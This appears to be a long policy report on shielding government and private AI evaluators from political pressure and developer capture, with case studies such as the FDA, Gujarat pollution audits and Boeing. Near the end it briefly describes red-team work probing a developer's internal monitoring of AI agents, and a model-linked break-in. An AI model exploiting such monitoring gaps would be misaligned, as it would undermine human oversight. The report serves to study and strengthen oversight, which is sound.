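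A match proves that the file the auditor sees hasn't changed since the evaluator published the fingerprint, so an official can't raise the threshold after seeing a favoured company's score. This would be especially useful in the United States, where the threshold is classified. It would also have strengthened CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4, whose readers had to take CAISI's word that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand.

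The evaluator could still cheat by publishing two fingerprints, one for a threshold of 50% and one for 60%, and later opening whichever file suited it. A numbered public register with one entry for each version of a test would prevent that. An evaluator might also refuse to open an embarrassing file, so the law should set a deadline for opening it, and the result shouldn't count if the evaluator misses the deadline. The test's fingerprint doesn't show that testers gave each model the promised effort, so the auditor also needs the logs, which the evaluator can fingerprint as soon as testing ends.

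A commitment also doesn't make the test a good one. For example, an official could use the scores in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report to choose a test that singles out one company's model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos scored 66%, though that gap could be chance. Of the models in the report, only Mythos would have exceeded a threshold of 50% on ExploitBench, and only GPT-5.5 would have exceeded a threshold of 68% on CTF-Archive. The official could commit to either test months ahead and follow it perfectly. The auditor therefore has to ask why the evaluator chose those tasks and that threshold, as well as check whether the file matches the commitment.

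### The FDA's vaccine rule

A regulator can also commit itself to a rule just by publishing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for Covid-19 vaccines in October 2020, during Trump's first term and four weeks before a presidential election.

The FDA wanted vaccine makers to follow at least half of the participants in their main trials for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so the wait had a medical rationale. The wait also made authorisation before the 3 November election practically impossible. Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready by then, and said in September that the White House "may or may not" approve the stricter guidance.

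The guidance then stalled at the White House for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA put the two-month requirement in briefing papers it posted for a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the formal guidance later that day, and Trump called the new rules a "political hit job". Pfizer reported on 9 November that its vaccine worked. It applied for authorisation on 20 November, after reaching the two-month mark, and the FDA granted it on 11 December.

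The FDA's handling of hydroxychloroquine that spring had been very different. Trump began promoting the malaria drug as a Covid treatment in March 2020, when there was little evidence that it worked. On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use of the drug from the national stockpile for some hospital patients who couldn't join a trial. It withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work and that its risks, including heart problems, outweighed its benefits.

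The FDA had published criteria for both hydroxychloroquine in the spring and vaccines in the autumn, but the vaccine criteria protected it better because they were much more specific. For hydroxychloroquine, the law required the FDA to find it reasonable to believe that the drug "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. In March 2020, almost any drug with some promising laboratory results could arguably have met that test. The vaccine rule included a two-month requirement that anyone could check. If officials had authorised a vaccine early, newspapers could have reported that they had broken their own rule.

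Other differences between the two cases may matter just as much. In March, doctors had almost nothing to offer dying patients, which is a legitimate reason to accept weak evidence, whereas vaccines go to healthy people. In September, the vaccine makers publicly promised not to apply until their trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. FDA staff, too, had months to regret the hydroxychloroquine decision. Pfizer didn't have its results until six days after the election, so the rule was never put to its hardest test. It may have delayed Pfizer's application by no more than 11 days.

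Political pressure continued after the standard was published. Several press accounts say that on 11 December Trump's chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign, though the commissioner disputed this account of their conversation. The vaccine had already met the published standard by then, so the argument was over whether to authorise it a few hours sooner, not whether to lower the standard.

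The two cases are therefore modest evidence that publishing a specific rule before the results arrive makes interference harder, but they give no evidence that publishing a vague rule helps. The framework that Axios described doesn't define "state-of-the-art" models, so officials would have nearly as much discretion if the White House published it. The FDA also needed a way to publish its rule, and it used its advisers' briefing papers while the formal guidance was held up. An AI evaluator that needs political permission for everything it publishes couldn't have done the same.

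## Protecting a government evaluator from political instruction

For much of 2026, officials could pause CAISI's reports, replace its director and change whom its staff answered to without asking Congress. A law could prevent some of this, but since June 2026, Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing the head of an agency that has power over companies.

### CAISI's year

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported only that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his paperwork. Fall resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety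 agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. The head of NIST then also became CAISI's acting director.

CAISI's reporting line changed too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage CAISI. It also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men. In November, two former officials described an informal version of this arrangement to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

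The June order gives Kratsios and Cairncross a say in which models the government reviews. If they also manage CAISI, the evaluator, they can influence how hard it tests those models and what it reports. Nobody has shown that they have influenced either.

The White House said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which is plausible given how often agencies had disagreed about AI that year. Supporters also argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. It needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Britain's experience gives this argument some support. The taskforce that became AISI reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary in 2023 and started with £100 million. Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly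 benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in November, but that is weak evidence against the supporters' argument because Congress controls the funding.

An evaluator can have access to the president without taking orders from the White House. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis, would include CAISI's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would give CAISI much of the prominence without changing who oversees it.

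### A founding statute and a home

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop. A commerce secretary can therefore rename, redirect or close it with a memorandum. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (March 2025) urged Congress to make it permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. The idea has support in both parties. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, announced a Senate bill from a Republican and a Democrat, and a House committee unanimously approved its own bill in June.

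A statute makes it harder to abolish an evaluator or quietly change its purpose, but it can also give officials new ways to influence it. The House bill would require CAISI both to measure the risks of AI and to ensure continued American leadership in it. A secretary could cite the second task when asking for a gentler report on an American model or a harsher one on a Chinese model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The bill also lists "economic security" among the risks and lets CAISI's director decide which systems it covers. Its provisions expire after five years, so CAISI would need the goodwill of whoever then controlled Congress.

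The evaluator's place in government determines who can pressure it. The commerce secretary oversees both CAISI and the office that administers export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June. A secretary who wanted to justify another such order could get the technical evidence from a subordinate. Moving the evaluator into the White House would remove that conflict but bring the evaluator closer to the president's political staff. The move might also make the evaluator's records harder to obtain, since the government has already cited the confidentiality of presidential communications to withhold its vetting framework.

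A separate agency with its own budget and lawyers would be better protected from a department's other interests. It would still be exposed to pressure from the president, and a small agency with no cabinet member to defend it can be an easy target for cuts. The House bill allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study turning CAISI into an agency within the department.

### Choosing and dismissing the head

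The House bill would have the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, would do the same, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

A published rule on conflicts of interest would have helped in Burns's case. It could bar anyone who had recently worked for a developer, or let them serve but keep them out of decisions about that company. The second seems better, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. Either version would guard against capture and make it harder to use someone's old job as a pretext for removing them, but a secretary could still choose a qualified loyalist.

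Requiring the Senate to confirm the director would give legislators a chance to reject such a person. But governments can leave an acting head in the post. US law generally allows this for 210 days after a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, and for longer while a nomination is pending. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a strong reason to please whoever makes the appointment.

Protection from dismissal used to be the main way to make an American agency independent. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats without alleging any of these, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

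In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. It struck down FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent behind it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the people, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. He argued that the president can't control them without being able to dismiss them. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC does this by making binding rules, judging cases against companies and suing them.

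An evaluator that could order a company to hold back a model would almost certainly meet that test. Congress could still give the evaluator's head a seven-year term, but the president could remove that person at any time.

### What Congress can still do

The ruling leaves more room for an evaluator that only measures. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. It also accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is one such agency. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them.

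Congress could put an AI evaluator in a similar position. The evaluator could test models and publish the results whether or not the president liked them, but it couldn't order a hold, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The executive branch would use the published results to decide whether to hold a model. This would suit a vetting regime well, since measuring a model's abilities and deciding whether to hold it should be separate tasks. One drawback is that if a developer refused to hand over its model, the executive branch would probably have to enforce any legal duty to do so. Another is that the evaluator would face pressure from the majority party in Congress instead of from the president.

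It is less clear whether Congress could protect the head of a purely technical body inside the executive branch. CAISI would be a good test case, because the House bill denies its director any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court also left open how far the ruling applies to "inferior officers", who are supervised by someone such as a cabinet secretary. The three dissenting justices predicted chaos as lower courts tried to answer these questions. They don't arise under the House bill, because it gives the director no protection.

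An AI evaluator is unlikely to get around the ruling by citing the Federal Reserve. On the same day, the Court decided five to four that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could keep her job while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The Fed's tradition goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI evaluator can't claim anything similar.

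Congress can also control how an agency acts instead of who runs it. The Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how many commissioners must be present or agree. Suppose a five-member board, with no more than three members from one party, needed four votes to hold back a model. The president's party couldn't punish a developer by itself. If the president dismissed the two opposition members, the remaining three couldn't hold back any model. The rule would still prevent politically motivated holds, though a president could protect a favoured developer by emptying seats. If the board instead needed four votes to clear a model, two dismissals would block every release, which would be far worse.

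A weaker safeguard is to require the government to explain a dismissal to Congress in advance. The law already requires this for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

### Protecting the staff and the budget

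Career staff run the tests, so protecting them matters at least as much as protecting the director. Ordinary civil-service rules make it hard to fire an engineer for reporting an unwelcome score, but they don't stop a manager from moving the engineer to another project or giving the next evaluation to someone more cooperative.

Those rules are also weakening. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed making it easier to dismiss about 50,000 career officials who influence policy, and the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may affect civil-service tenure generally. A founding statute could reduce the risk by stating that testers measure models and do not make policy. The House bill would let the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay, which should help CAISI compete with the companies for staff, but it gives them no special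 protection against dismissal.

Politicians can punish an evaluator by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he later withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for three years. But an authorisation only allows Congress to provide the money. Congress usually decides the actual amount each year, so an evaluator that embarrassed a powerful legislator could have its budget cut in the next annual decision.

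An appropriation that lasted five years would remove most of that threat. Congress went further with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But the bureau's own leadership could still turn down the money, and in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau didn't need its next payment. Long-term funding therefore has to come with a duty to spend it on the evaluator's work.

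An underfunded evaluator is also easier for industry to capture. If CAISI can't afford enough computing power or specialist staff, it will depend on developers for both. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. Companies are entitled to ask for this, but the money should come from taxpayers, or from a fixed charge on all developers that none of them can withhold.

### Instructions in writing, results on time

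The protections so far do little to prevent private requests from officials. An official could phone the evaluator and ask it to test one company's model for another week, or to delay reporting on another until after an election, without any outsider knowing.

A statute could require that any outside instruction to the evaluator about a particular model or developer be written and signed. The evaluator would publish the instruction within 30 days, or show it to reviewers with security clearance if it contained secrets. Staff could ignore any such instruction that was not written and signed. General directions, such as an order to put more work into biological risks, would still be legitimate, but the evaluator would have to publish them immediately. This rule would have prevented the six-month delay in reporting that two White House officials had been invited to help manage CAISI.

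This rule is probably more likely to survive *Slaughter* than a complete ban on instructions. A ban would remove control that the Court says a president must have, while disclosure leaves that control in place and makes it visible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A rule for a single agency isn't quite general, so it could still be challenged.

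Requiring disclosure of instructions has no effect when officials only hint at what they want, or when the director already knows what the secretary wants. It also depends on staff reporting breaches. An inspector general is no longer a safe choice to receive those reports, so staff should also be able to report breaches to the senior members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees.

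A duty to publish prevents officials from suppressing a result. The House bill leaves publication to the director's discretion and bars CAISI from publishing developer-supplied information without the developer's consent. The consent requirement would protect trade secrets, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing information. A better rule would require the evaluator to publish its own scores and margins of error within a fixed number of days of finishing a test, without anyone's approval.

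The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its employment reports well in advance, which makes bad figures hard to withhold. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and revised its figures for the previous two months down by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours, despite her four-year term, but the figures were already public. Her successors may still have taken the dismissal as a warning, and a fixed publication date can't stop an official from influencing a test before it is finished.

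### Britain and the European Union

The British institute and the EU's AI Office have quite different protections from CAISI's and from each other's.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive action | No founding statute | AI Act and a Commission decision of 2024 |
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
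| Power over a model's release | None of its own | None | Through the Commission, which can request restrictions or a recall and fine a developer that refuses |
| Who can direct it | Commerce secretary and, increasingly, the White House | Ministers | Commissioners, but not national governments |

Formally, AISI is about as exposed to political instruction as CAISI. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, shifted its work towards national security and crime, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. None of this needed legislation. The change counts as democratic direction because ministers announced it openly and applied it to every developer, but a minister with worse motives could have redirected the institute just as easily.

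AISI nevertheless kept publishing evaluations of American models in 2026, including its April report on Anthropic's Mythos. One likely reason is that its budget covers its own experts and computing power. Another is that it can't block a release, so ministers have less to gain from distorting its results. Ministers do have commercial reasons to please developers. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day it renamed the institute. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic and fiscal forecasts, is a model for stronger protection. A 2011 act gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair.

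The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers but is barely separate from the European Commission. The AI Act treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, so the same institution can test a model, judge whether its developer has broken the law and impose the fine. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which should protect the office if, say, the French government wanted lenient treatment for Mistral, a French developer. The ban offers less protection against the Commission's own priorities, which include trade with the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

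The Act's clearest ban on instructions applies to its scientific panel, the outside experts who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. They must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in that work, and each must publish a declaration of interests. But the panel can only advise the Commission, which decides what to do.

### Independence and accountability

Roberts also argues in the opinion that independent agencies weaken democratic accountability. When officials use power badly, the public should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a president can't dismiss an official, voters can't punish the president for keeping that official in office. The Court added that independent agencies aren't free of politics, because they tend to become more obedient to Congress.

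A serious objection to letting an independent body set the acceptable level of risk is that voters would have no way to reverse its decisions. If its experts were so cautious that no new model could pass, they would be making a choice that affects the whole economy. The objection is much weaker when the body only measures risk, because elected politicians could still choose which risks to measure and what limits to set. They would lose only the ability to change an individual company's score.

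Secret control also makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition under which a body is accountable if outsiders can see what it does, it has to justify itself to a competent forum, and that forum can impose consequences. An informal reporting line to the White House fails the first condition because the public can't see the instructions, and so can't blame the president's advisers for them. Rost rated the accountability of the FDA's system for AI medical devices as strong, citing its public decision summaries, advisory committees and oversight by Congress. The president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner at will, so a body can be accountable on this definition without being independent, though the ratings are one person's judgement.

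An independent evaluator would still make some choices that affect the result, such as the size of the elicitation budget. Ministers should therefore be able to overrule it, provided they do so in writing, publish their reasons and leave the original result on the record.

### Whether formal independence works

The best-known evidence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, using indices of how free each central bank was from its government. Countries with more independent banks had lower inflation. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse where banks were more independent.

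A correlation among 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that both came from a financial sector that disliked inflation and had enough influence to get its way. Germans, who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, might have kept prices stable under almost any law.

Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. Stronger legal protection was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. Argentine law, for example, gave governors four-year terms, but by custom they offered to resign when the government changed, and they lasted about a year.

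Studies of regulators disagree about how much legal protection matters. Martino Maggetti compared agencies in several West European countries in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop concluded in 2013 that formal independence did make a difference, as did the strength of the rule of law. AISI has worked fairly freely without legal protection, which fits Maggetti's finding.

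These findings apply only loosely to AI testing. Inflation figures appear every month, so the public eventually notices if a central bank gives in to politicians. An AI evaluator that gives in may produce a report that looks normal. Leadership turnover is easier to observe, and CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Frequent departures can have innocent causes, but they still give the next director good reason to doubt that the job is secure. If the president can dismiss the head of an American evaluator, rules requiring written instructions and fixed publication dates probably protect it better than a long term of office, because outsiders can often see when someone breaks those rules.

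## Using evaluators outside government

A president can dismiss the head of CAISI but not the staff of a private laboratory. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore have licensed companies or non-profit organisations test models, while the government decides what models must achieve and inspects the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues for this partly on the grounds that *Slaughter* will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. Private testers are instead at risk of pressure from developers, who control their access to models and often their income.

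### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper. In their design, the government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and requires each developer to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark thought governments lacked the speed and expertise to write detailed rules themselves. By 2023 Clark had co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to buy oversight under this scheme.

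The design works best when the government can observe the outcomes. Car accidents are common enough to count, but engineered pandemics are too rare to show how well a regulator of frontier models is performing. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods, which takes much of the expertise that the design assumes the government lacks. Developers would also choose their own regulators, who might compete by being lenient.

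Later proposals give the private body a narrower job. An independent verification organisation tests whether a model meets requirements someone else wrote. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats the organisation's findings as evidence and leaves regulators, courts and insurers to decide the consequences. The US institute tried something similar in 2025 with Scale AI, which described an arrangement in which the government creates benchmarks and independent bodies run the tests.

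Kalkar and colleagues also list the American laws and bills on outside evaluators. These differ in who would license the evaluators and whether anyone has to use one.

| Law or bill | Who licenses evaluators | Who must use one |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection (up to five, as a pilot) | Nobody |
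| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | No body named | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628, introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft | CAISI | Frontier developers, twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |

Of the states covered here, only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, but it lets them choose which one. The auditor must be "competent" and financially independent of frontier companies, but no licensing body decides who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an optional fee from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit.

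OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed outside evaluation in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) explains that OpenAI's blueprint combines an annual private audit with a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that the audit would test a company's compliance with its own safety framework. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main claims.

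Khan also questions whether the country needs a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess and a government team could be faster and more independent. This is a strong argument against building a large market. But a government team would be independent of the companies but not of officials, and the events at CAISI in 2026 show how easily officials could change its leadership and reporting lines.

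### How a licensed regime would run

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed design. A licensing body that runs no tests itself would approve evaluators for particular kinds of work, so a laboratory approved to test hacking would need separate approval to assess biological risks. For now, the body could check expertise, security and quality control, as accreditors of other testing laboratories do. But no institution yet certifies individual AI evaluators, and many questions about frontier models have no validated test.

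Before testing begins, the evaluator files a plan that specifies the model version, the methods and the access it needs. A developer that refuses a request has to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the evidence is still inadequate, the evaluator can report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer could pass by withholding evidence that might count against it. A vetting law would have to specify the consequences of such a report, or officials could treat it as a pass for one company and a failure for another.

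The conflict-of-interest rules would keep people off an assessment if they or their immediate family hold shares in the developer. The rules would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they test, much as US law has restricted financial auditors since 2002. Strict rules would exclude some obvious candidates. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, a few months after Scale AI announced its role with the US institute. The consultancy Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to evaluate Anthropic's models, had already formed a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude.

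Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and its administrator would pay evaluators for each agreed stage of work they completed, whatever they found. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they didn't get the top grade. The fee in the clearinghouse proposal is optional, which would make the fund easier to start but leave it dependent on its contributors. If five developers paid equal shares and one withdrew over a report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would put an independent manager in charge of pooled money, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors acting together.

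The proposals differ on how to assign evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, to prevent "evaluator shopping". Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for each assessment and that a committee choose among the qualified bidders by rotation or competition. The committee could match specialists to difficult models, but it could also send the harshest evaluator to a company the government dislikes, which random assignment would prevent.

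After an assessment, the developer and the licensing body receive the full report, and the public gets a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. A developer that disputes a finding can ask for a second opinion from a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators publish more. As long as they protected confidential information, they could generally publish their concerns about the risk report and how the developer treated them.

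The licensing body would check a random sample of assessments, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. It would set a deadline for correcting minor faults. An evaluator that drew an unsupported conclusion would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense, and the licensing body could revoke its licence for serious or repeated failures.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose the auditors

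The best evidence for random assignment and pooled payment comes from environmental inspection in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative that included random assignment and pooled payment, and published the results in 2013.

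The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

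Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that chimneys emit, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The same audit firms often worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Factories audited under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters cut it most.

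The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, or only the pooled payment, might get a much smaller effect.

The market for AI evaluation is also far smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor who offended one could still expect plenty of work, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a tester who offends one may lose access to a large part of the field. If three organisations are qualified to test a model for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, a random draw can only choose between the other two, and a developer can build relationships with both in advance.

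Repeat checks should transfer better to AI evaluation. A second team can run the same model version on the same tasks, whereas it can't measure last month's smoke. Rerunning a random fifth of the automated tasks would cost little, but checking an uplift study with human volunteers would be much more expensive. The right answer is also less certain for a model than for a chimney, which emits a definite amount of dust. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model because they elicit its abilities differently.

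The dishonesty in Gujarat favoured the companies. The experiment didn't test whether auditors would resist officials who wanted a factory to fail. Random assignment should help there too, since it stops officials from choosing the auditor, but officials could still pressure whichever auditor was assigned.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking. The FAA had long relied on industry engineers to certify parts of aircraft designs. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that, by late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

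Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development without sending the FAA an updated safety assessment. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the system in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the agency did not. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding representatives said they perceived potential undue pressure.

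Delegation was one of several causes. The FAA also misjudged what it did see, and Boeing was under heavy commercial pressure to match a new Airbus. Still, the people who knew most worked for Boeing, whose product they were judging. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these representatives itself and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with them.

The aftermath shows how hard it is for a regulator to withdraw a licence from a tester it depends on. The FAA took back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, but it left most of Boeing's delegated powers in place and returned some of the certificate work in September 2025. An AI licensing body with only two or three qualified evaluators to choose from would find it similarly hard to remove one.

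### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators can examine how a company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, which nobody can judge from a finished model alone. They work on the company's premises, as Boeing's representatives did, but other organisations employ them.

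*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two trials that came before those promises. In March, one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

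METR's next assignment at Anthropic was longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

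Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This arrangement is better than a veto, but readers still can't check a conclusion if its main evidence has been redacted.

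Such access can still expose a misleading statement. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator with access only to the finished model couldn't have compared the two versions.

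METR has also published a clearly unfavourable verdict. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

That record weakens, but doesn't defeat, the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also points out that METR is small and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's candour may overcome the problem of its social ties, but only a legal right of access would prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access.

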